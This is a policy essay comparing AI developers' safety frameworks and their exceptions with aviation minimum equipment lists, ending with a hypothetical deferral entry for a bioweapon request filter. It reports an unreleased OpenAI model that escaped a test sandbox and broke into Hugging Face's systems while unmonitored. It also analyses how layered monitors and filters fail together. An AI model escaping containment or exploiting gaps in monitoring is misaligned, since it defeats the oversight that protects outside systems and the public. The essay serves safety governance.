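Some AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they must have in place before they train, use or release a powerful model. Each developer chooses which dangerous abilities to cover, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels of ability. A safeguard might be a filter on dangerous requests, a monitor that checks the model's actions, or security against theft of the model. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. This put Astra at OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, so it needed stronger safeguards.

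These frameworks are largely voluntary. The developer writes the rules, decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and can change the rules later. An airline, by contrast, needs the FAA's approval for its minimum equipment list. Aviation practice suggests five questions about an AI developer's exceptions: whether the exception is listed in advance, who approves it, what replaces the missing safeguard, when the exception ends, and who outside the company is told.

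### How firm the underlying rules are

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once had a strict default rule, as aviation does. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company's first policy, from 2023, listed the safeguards for each capability level. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to have the necessary safeguards in place before deploying a model that had passed a threshold. It also had a provision for a model that needed safeguards Anthropic could not yet implement. An airline faces much the same problem when a part is broken and it has no spare.

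Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers of the most capable models make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely, but does not commit Anthropic to meeting that standard unilaterally. Anthropic also stopped listing the controls that future models will need, because it had found such lists "overly rigid".

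The change is understandable, because nobody knows exactly which safeguards next year's models will need. But without a list, it is harder to tell when a safeguard is missing. An employee checking for a "strong argument" has to work out what is required, much like a pilot whose minimum equipment list reads "As required by 14 CFR".

According to the critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar weakness because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident the company must be that a safeguard works. If so, OpenAI could accept a weak safeguard without needing an exception. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

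### Four kinds of exception

Anthropic's policy contains three kinds of exception. The company exempts some trusted users from the filters that block dangerous requests. It can depart from the safeguards described in its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It can also go ahead with a risky model partly because competitors' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

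| | Trusted users exempt from filters | Departure from a described safeguard | Going ahead because of competitors | Adjustment after a competitor's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Anthropic, section 1 | Anthropic, sections 3.2 and 3.3 | Anthropic, sections 3.3 and 3.4, Appendix A | The Decoder, on OpenAI's framework, version 2 |
| Listed in advance? | Yes | No, it could affect any safeguard | Yes, in general terms | Yes, in general terms |
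| Who approves it? | Nobody named | Nobody named for a single departure | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI |
| What replaces the safeguard? | Access controls | For lasting changes, a "strong attempt" to avoid significantly more risk | Nothing specific | Overall risk must not increase |
| When does it end? | No date | No date | No date | No date |
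| Who outside is told? | The public, in general terms, through Risk Reports | The public, usually in a later Risk Report | The public, in a Risk Report | The public, through reports with each new model |

The exemption for trusted users most resembles an entry in a minimum equipment list, because it names the safeguard and the people exempt from it. While planning these safeguards in October 2024, Anthropic expected to vet each partner's trustworthiness and the benefits of the proposed use. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, calls this vetting a "compensating control" and gives safety testing as an example of work that might need the exemption. The vetting serves the same purpose as an operations procedure, but the exemption has no deadline for restoring the normal safeguard.

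#### Departures from a described safeguard

Anthropic has more freedom to depart from the safeguards in its Risk Reports. It must either follow the practices it has described or track and report "noteworthy" departures. Outsiders can compare the descriptions with later practice. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a detailed appendix on monitoring internal use of its models, including the limitations of that monitoring.

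Under the policy, Anthropic should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The policy expressly excludes temporary changes from this expectation, but doesn't define "temporary". Aviation regulators, by contrast, apply their conditions to temporary faults.

Outsiders may not learn for months that Anthropic has departed from a safeguard requirement. Each Risk Report covers the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report can follow six months later. If Anthropic switched off a monitor the day after that date, it might not have to disclose this for about seven months. It could disclose the change sooner, but under its policy, the next report is the usual place to do so. By comparison, an American airline should notify the FAA within 24 hours of extending a repair deadline.

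#### Exceptions based on competitors

Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model also depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

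If instead a competitor is about to release an equally capable model with weak safeguards, neither promise requires Anthropic to wait, because it has no lead and its competitors do not all have strong measures. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the promises don't cover.

Anthropic justifies these conditions by arguing that a careful developer gains little by pausing alone. If others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument is more persuasive for misuse than for loss of control, though the policy doesn't limit it to misuse. If a criminal can get the same help from a competitor's unprotected model, a strict filter on Claude prevents less harm. But a badly controlled model at another company doesn't make Anthropic's own model safer, and may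 add a second danger.

Anthropic requires more approval for this exception than for the others, though all the approvers are part of its own governance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and tell the board afterwards. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that Anthropic created, must also approve the report.

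### OpenAI and the missing monitor

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

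Nobody seems to have approved this as an exception. OpenAI made this kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs only afterwards, so there was probably no requirement to waive. Without a monitor, the company was relying on the sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain the model, so an analyst looking for the next critical failure would have started with the sandbox.

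OpenAI paused about two weeks of training that prepared models for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Its new monitoring checks signals inside the model for every token (a small unit of text) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing required. If computing power is the bottleneck, a ten-day training run would take 12 days on the same machines. AI developers therefore have a reason to want exceptions, much as airlines do when a repair would delay a flight.

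By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the sandbox. It has also held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

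The post explains well what protects people when one safeguard fails. OpenAI uses several layers and relies more on containment during training, when it is less sure how a model will behave. The post is weaker on approval. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so a reader can't tell which decisions get that scrutiny.

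OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models in "most" settings, including all internal uses where a model has tools. A minimum equipment list would name the remaining settings and the conditions for each. It would also set a date for adding the missing monitors, unless OpenAI could show that those settings didn't need them.

### Anthropic and a late evaluation

Anthropic's update page describes a much smaller lapse in 2024. The company's policy at the time required it to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Anthropic said the delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation, the techniques that draw out a model's full ability, which made the tests better. It then changed the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

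Anthropic doubled the testing interval for every later round. The reason is sensible, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But an airline that repairs something three days late has to get an extension, and the normal deadline still applies to the next fault. Anthropic also found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. That would be a good reason to allow more time, but it also makes the earlier results less reliable.

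Anthropic answered two of the five questions clearly. The overrun lasted three days, and the company disclosed it publicly in October 2024, though no regulator required it to. It did not name anyone who had approved the delay in advance. The policy had no extension procedure, and Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility and a better way of tracking compliance.

Anthropic handled a later problem more like an airline. By February 2026, it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It partly made up for this uncertainty by publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, even though a safety argument was formally required only if the model had crossed the threshold.

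### When the safeguards become due

For an AI developer, the equivalent of logging a fault is deciding that a model or the company has crossed a threshold, and this can be very hard to judge.

Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated research under its July policy if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of progress has doubled, AI probably accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the pace is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

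METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold for doubling the pace of progress. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic bases the decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, not on current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second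 concerns the company's research as a whole.

Anthropic must have an independent reviewer examine a Risk Report if the report covers "highly capable" models and the public version omits important information. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold. But the company can now meet the threshold because of its expected pace, even if no existing model has crossed it. On a narrow reading, the November decision would not make outside review compulsory, but on a broader reading it would, since Anthropic says the threshold is meant to reflect its definition of a highly capable model. Anthropic's policy has its Responsible Scaling Officer settle such ambiguities, whereas an airline could ask its principal inspector.

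### Who can check from outside

METR had much better access than most outsiders. It spent about 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewed staff, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It takes donations but no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

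But METR had access at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That may be true, but McCandlish is also the Responsible Scaling Officer, so he was defending limits on the scrutiny of a policy he oversees.

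Timing also limits this kind of review. METR published its findings on 5 November, more than two months after the August report, which was soon enough to influence later decisions but too late to stop someone using a model for a week without its monitor.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, could notice such a gap while it was still open. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic, which he heads, has begun working with them, and he proposes that the law require both embedded evaluators and audits. Without such a law, a company that volunteers for this scrutiny can presumably also end it. The evaluators' usefulness will depend on whether they can report a missing safeguard without the company's permission, and on who receives the report.

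Anthropic also plans to have a third party check about once a year whether it has followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic reported a departure from its safeguards without judging whether the departure was safe.

Employees may be the first to notice a missing safeguard. Anthropic lets them report violations of the policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can compare them with what they see at work. The formal reports go to people within the company's governance. If Anthropic confirms a violation that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly tell its board but need not tell the public.

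European law overlaps in part with developers' own safeguard requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks under the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework can go beyond current legal requirements. Where it does, the company could presumably relax its own rule without breaking the law, and outsiders might be able to hold it only to its published commitments.

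## Whether AI safeguards could be deferred under the same rules

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to govern AI safeguards with a minimum equipment list. The entry and argument below are original analysis, and no developer is known to have tried them.

Others have proposed related ideas. A draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards, sets out a framework for AI systems that manage computer networks, including "graceful degradation" and absolute prohibitions. *Degradation and Recovery*, a page on a personal website, notes that nuclear engineers define a degraded operating mode for each level of equipment failure, and argues that systems of AI agents need an equivalent. A minimum equipment list would add a deadline and people with the authority to refuse.

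Anthropic uses small AI systems called classifiers to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, these classifiers did not run on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

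### A hypothetical entry

Suppose a developer has released a model that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The developer protects it with five layers, similar to the safeguards that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025):

- training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests;
- a request filter, which checks each request before the model receives it;
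- an answer filter, which checks the request and the answer together;
- identity checks on accounts, with bans for suspicious users;
- later review of conversations for signs of misuse.

Anthropic uses a similar combination on a released model and acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* that none of these mechanisms is perfect alone.

Now suppose a faulty software update disables the request filter. A hypothetical entry for it might look like this:

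| Column | Hypothetical entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Request filter for biological weapons |
| Repair interval | A (72 hours, counted from the last test the filter passed) |
| Layers installed | 5 |
| Layers required | 4 |
| Remarks or exceptions | (M) (O) May be inoperative provided that: (a) only accounts that the developer vetted before the outage can use the model, and (b) engineers have tested the other four layers together, with the request filter off, and the results meet the approved standard, and (c) trained staff review every flagged conversation within one hour, and (d) no other safeguard against biological misuse is inoperative |
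| Extension | One, of up to 72 hours, if the developer notifies an outside body before the first deadline |
| Repeated outages | A second outage within 30 days gets only the time left over from the first. After a third, the developer cannot defer the repair again until it has found the cause |

The maintenance procedure is the technical check in proviso (b). The operations procedures are the limit on accounts and the extra monitoring. If the developer cannot meet a proviso, or the time runs out, it must withdraw the model from everyone until the filter works.

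Users without vetted accounts would get an older, less capable model. Anthropic already does something like this for individual requests. In June 2026 the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's announcement that requests flagged by some of Fable 5's safeguards would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The older model would need its own working safeguards if it could also give dangerous help.

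Proviso (d) comes from the international definition of a master list. SKYbrary's *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)* quotes the definition as identifying items "which individually may be unserviceable" at the start of a flight. An entry for one broken filter therefore doesn't show what happens when two are broken at once.

The repair deadline counts from the last successful test, whereas in aviation it normally counts from when someone records the fault. A filter can fail without anyone noticing, so if the deadline had counted from the log entry, Anthropic would have had a fresh 72 hours after eleven months without the filters. Counting from the last successful test also gives the developer a reason to test often, because with weekly tests the deadline may have passed before anyone knows about the fault. A developer that tests every ten minutes loses at most ten minutes of repair time.

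The extension brings the maximum to six days, the same as for a category B item in the United States. Unlike an airline, the developer would have to give notice before extending, so that the outside body could object while the model was still within its original limit. The rule on repeated outages prevents the developer from using a brief repair to restart the time limit.

### Testing the argument

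The case for this entry rests on five premises:

1. The developer knows how much protection it loses without the filter.
2. The remaining layers fail independently of one another.
3. The substitute measures work.
4. The model runs without the filter only briefly.
5. Someone independent can refuse the deferral.

If all five are true, the developer can keep serving a small group of users for a few days without exceeding a risk level that someone else has approved.

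#### What the developer loses without the filter

Clymer and colleagues offer a way to estimate this. The developer pays a red team to try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each person takes. Threat experts then estimate how many people might attempt to cause large-scale harm, how long they would persist and how much damage a successful attempt would do.

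The annual risk is R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt, where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from each success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower the risk by slowing each step, so more people give up before they succeed.

An invented example shows how this could support an entry. Suppose a project needs 60 answers and someone can use three a day, so it would take 20 days without safeguards. If all five layers together add two days per answer, the project takes 140 days. If losing the request filter halves that delay, the project takes 80 days. If 2% of people who try would persist for 140 days but 10% would persist for 80, permanently losing the filter makes success five times as likely.

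A 72-hour loss of the request filter has a much smaller effect in this example. The user gets about 1.3 answers in three days with every layer working and about 2.3 without the filter, so the outage adds about one answer out of 60.

This result depends on the user working at a steady pace. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices would not benefit much from extra requests each day. A better-prepared user might, and would then gain far more from a short outage. Their model also covers only novices with less than $30,000 who must spend at least two weeks on an attempt, and they call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer could use the method to compare the safeguards with and without one layer, but would learn much less about the effect on experts or on harm that can be done quickly.

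#### Whether the remaining layers fail independently

The usual argument for layers of safeguards is that their failure rates multiply. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail together, the combined failure rate is still 10%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) criticizes everyone for recommending layers without saying what a layer is worth.

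Some researchers have begun to measure it. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on actions that an AI agent proposes to take, such as running a command. One check used fixed rules and the others were AI models acting as judges. The test set had 560 dangerous actions that the checks ought to have stopped:

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected to miss together, if independent | Missed together |
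|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers using the formula ln(P) ÷ ln(g), where P is the share of actions that both checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges in the table, ln(0.052) ÷ ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge adds about a third of a layer. Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a rule-based check and a judge to about 1.9 to 2.1, with any action passed to a human counted as a miss.

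In the hypothetical entry, the obvious backup for the request filter is the answer filter. If both are AI models, they may miss many of the same requests, so the four remaining layers could provide less protection than their number suggests. A control of a different kind, such as limiting who can use the model, is probably a better substitute.

A layer's accuracy alone is also a poor guide to how much protection would be lost without it. Yang improved the rule-based check so that it missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the combined result didn't improve because the judges had already caught every additional action that would have affected it. The relevant figure for a deferral is how many dangerous requests get past the remaining safeguards when one is switched off.

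Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reached a similar practical conclusion about seven chatbot safeguards. They could not show that any pair failed independently, and part of the overlap in failures arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered. Where they could make a clear comparison, estimates based on testing safeguards one at a time understated how often attacks succeeded against the full set. The entry therefore requires engineers to test the remaining layers together.

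Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers can measure whether two safeguards fail together only if both sometimes fail. A developer with very strong safeguards may have too few failures to learn from. The results of this test can also become outdated. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research finding that different AI models make more similar errors as they become more capable, so the developer would need to redo the analysis for each new model.

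The premise therefore does not hold in general. A developer might still justify a particular combination of safeguards, but Yang's more encouraging result for mixed checks came from tests in which no attacker adapted to the checks.

#### Whether the substitutes work

Vetting would keep most of the public away from the unfiltered model, but it would be less effective against people who know enough to be dangerous. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports five cases in which Anthropic blocked activity that could have supported biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not assert that they intended harm. They might have passed a credential check, so the developer would have to approve a specific project and limit the account to it.

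The extra monitoring works only if someone acts on it. In Yang's tests, some checks could send a doubtful action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether these referrals were counted as successes or failures. A developer that counts referrals as protection needs reviewers who can keep up with them.

For example, suppose 2,000 vetted accounts each have 20 conversations a day and the remaining safeguards flag 1% of them. Staff would have to review 400 conversations a day. At ten minutes each, that would take about 67 hours, or at least nine people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing every flagged conversation is therefore feasible for a small group of users but impractical for millions.

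Even if a review happens quickly, it comes after the model has answered. The review can prevent the next answer, so it works better for projects that need many exchanges than for those that need only one.

#### How short the exposure is

Anthropic's contractors had 133 million exchanges without filters over eleven months, or about 400,000 a day if they used the platforms at a steady rate. At that rate, a 72-hour limit would have reduced the number to about 1.2 million.

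But the effects of a safeguard outage can last longer than the outage. Once mechanics repair a failed generator, the aircraft no longer faces the added risk from a second generator failure. But if a model gives someone dangerous information while a filter is down, that person still has the information after the filter is repaired.

Clymer and colleagues give their hypothetical developer one month to respond to a rising risk. In their simulation, a method of defeating all the safeguards appears suddenly, but the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold because most attempts are slow. They acknowledge that a month would be too long if a user could cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question. Even 72 hours may be too long for these threats. The interval in the entry would have to be based on an analysis of the fastest plausible harm,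 with no deferral if that harm takes only hours.

#### Whether someone independent can refuse

An airline captain can refuse an aircraft even when the list permits the flight. Nobody at an AI developer has quite the same role, but the developer could create one by giving the power to withdraw the model to an on-call safety engineer who does not report to the people responsible for revenue or the release schedule. Embedded evaluators could have the same power if their agreement with the company included it.

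The regulator's role is harder to fill. Common Dreams quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complaining that the country relies on AI companies to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction. For the hypothetical entry, a government AI security institute could review the provisos in advance and receive notice of extensions, but the developer could ignore its objections unless the law gave the institute the power to refuse.

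This premise is false today for most developers, but a government or a company could make it true more easily than the other premises, because that depends more on authority and staffing than on new research.

### Safeguards that nobody should defer

Some safeguards should have no entry, however short the deadline:

- **Protection against theft of the model.** A thief can run a stolen copy without the developer's filters, and no later repair will recover it.
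- **Containment during dangerous tests.** If a model can attack outside systems, the closed environment has to work before the test starts. The Hugging Face breach followed a failure of this kind of containment.
- **The means to restrict or shut down the model.** Every other deferral depends on the developer being able to withdraw the model when the time runs out.
- **The logs and alarms that detect failed safeguards.** Without them, nobody knows when the clock started or whether the provisos still hold.
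- **Tests for dangerous abilities before a new model's release.** These determine which safeguards the model needs.
- **The last working layer against a catastrophic harm.** EASA does not let a single further failure lead to catastrophe on the strength of engineering judgement alone, and an AI developer has less experience to base its judgement on.

These bans should apply to a safeguard's overall function, not to each of its components. A data centre may have dozens of controls against theft, and one broken camera need not shut it down if guards can watch the same door. But the developer may not operate if the protection as a whole falls below its approved standard. Similarly, an airliner can leave with one of its two radios broken, but not both. A routine retest of an existing model could also run a few days late under an extension, as long as nobody has made the model more capable in the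 meantime.

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot defer any safeguard built into it. Deferral assumes a later repair, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people control.

### Objections to the comparison

Unlike mechanical faults, attackers deliberately look for weaknesses. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes a user who tried to reach less restricted models after Claude refused a request. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that layered defences are unlikely to be sufficient on their own, partly because they focus on preventing accidents. A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic is of little use for predicting how often the remaining layers will fail against someone searching for requests that they all miss.

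The best reply is that airlines can already defer repairs to some equipment that protects against deliberate attack, such as the cockpit door lock. But a hijacker has to be aboard that particular aircraft, while someone attacking an online model can do so from anywhere and try again after a ban. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. The company bans accounts for many kinds of violation, so weapons may have been involved in only a few cases, but the number shows how much unwanted use an open service attracts.

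The entry therefore has to assume that attackers will find any gap open to the public. Limiting access to accounts vetted before the outage prevents attackers from exploiting the gap by opening new accounts. The developer should also tell the outside body about the outage immediately, but otherwise keep it confidential until the repair. This is less open than aviation, where anyone can know that airlines fly with broken equipment, but announcing that a filter is missing would help the people the filter is meant to stop.

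Another difficulty is that a minimum equipment list modifies an approved design, and AI models have no comparable certification. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's structural requirements can apply to the documents that govern AI systems, but not to the systems themselves. A regulator could require each entry to name the safeguard, the conditions for deferring it and the deadline for restoring it, even if the regulator could not certify the model's behaviour.

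A safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could supply a partial baseline. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out a plan to use safety cases to justify releasing models, relying on explicit safeguards once a model has dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues' example safety case includes the claim that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available. Deferring a safeguard would make that claim false, so the entry for the deferral would have to be an approved amendment to the safety case.

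Their evidence for this claim is the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to remove the safeguards. Anthropic's missing filters suggest a gap in that evidence, since a developer can also fail to run its own safeguard on part of its service. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, calls the debate about safety cases for advanced AI nascent and wants to rebuild the approach on methods from other safety-critical industries. A weak safety case would be a poor baseline for deciding whether a safeguard can be deferred.

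Critics could object that without failure rates, nobody can calculate an acceptable repair interval. But aviation regulators still rely on judgement for many items, and AI developers can collect data faster than airlines could, by testing a copy of the model with one safeguard switched off.

Testing can't easily establish very low failure rates, though. If engineers try 3,000 independent requests and none gets through, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tests without a failure. These figures also assume that real users choose requests the same way testers do, but attackers won't. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a safeguard's strength changed with the type of attack and the model it protected. For now, developers would have to rely on judgement and strict provisos, and should not present the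 72 hours as precisely calculated.

A mistake is more serious with AI because an airline defers a repair on one aircraft, while a filter that fails on a widely used model may fail for millions of people at once. To take invented numbers, suppose a model has 10 million accounts and one in 100,000 belongs to someone who would use it to cause mass harm. If the filter failed, 100 such people would have access to the unfiltered model. If only 2,000 vetted accounts kept access, the expected number at the same rate would be 0.02. Even if dangerous users were 100 times as common among vetted biologists, the expected number would be two. Limiting access can therefore matter much more than shortening the repair deadline, but the vetting has to be good.

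A developer with central control of a model can restrict it everywhere within minutes and repair it for everyone with one update, whereas grounding a fleet strands passengers and leaves aircraft in the wrong places. An AI regulator could therefore set stricter limits than an airline could reasonably meet.

The hardest objection to answer is that a permitted exception may become routine. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which looked to aerospace for lessons about auditing AI, warns that complex systems tend to drift toward unsafe conditions without constant vigilance, and that competing business interests can compromise standards. Dung and Mai argue that the more a safety measure reduces performance, the stronger the incentive to proceed without it. A company could therefore keep putting off the repair of a filter that annoys users or slows the model down.

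The limit on repeated outages would help, especially if software enforced it by withdrawing the model automatically. The developer should also report the total hours each safeguard was out of service, so that ten short outages count as much as one long one. But the developer could still ask for longer intervals, broader vetting or entries for more safeguards, and the approving body would have to be willing to refuse these requests, even though each may look reasonable compared with the last.

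### The case against a rule with no exceptions

A simpler rule would bar a developer from running the model while any required safeguard was missing. This would be easier with software than in aviation, because engineers can design the service to stop if the filter does not respond. Nobody would have to vet users or argue about extensions.

Taking a service offline until its filter is repaired might cause little disruption. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) records an interruption in which users filed more than 2,000 outage reports and the company restored service within an hour. If developers could repair most filters that quickly, they would rarely need 72 hours. Users would also press them to restore an offline service, which they don't do when only a filter is missing, because the service still works normally for everyone and perhaps slightly better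 for some.

People under pressure may break a strict rule and keep quiet about it. Pilots sometimes leave faults out of the log until they reach their main base, and Air Canada crews used to get unauthorised relief from a list that managers called absolute. An AI engineer has a similar reason to wait for more evidence before reporting a weak filter if they know the report will shut down a service used by hospitals and large companies. The temptation to wait is greatest when the filter has only partly failed. *Degradation and Recovery* describes an agent that keeps producing output of declining quality as the hardest failure to detect, and a filter that still runs but misses more requests than before would not trigger an automatic shutdown.

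With a deferral, an engineer who finds a fault can report it, restrict access and get a fixed time to repair it, instead of hiding the problem or closing the service. Anthropic's eleven months without filters show that a safeguard can be missing for a long time while the service continues. They don't prove that a strict rule led anyone to conceal a fault, and an exception procedure would not have helped until somebody noticed the fault.

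An automatic shutdown is simpler and safer when a filter fails completely, has a reliable alarm and can usually be repaired in an hour. A deferral makes more sense when the fault is partial, the repair may take days and vetted users have an important need for the model. Reporting a fault and obtaining a deferral would then have to be easier than hiding the fault, but not so easy that developers preferred deferring to repairing.
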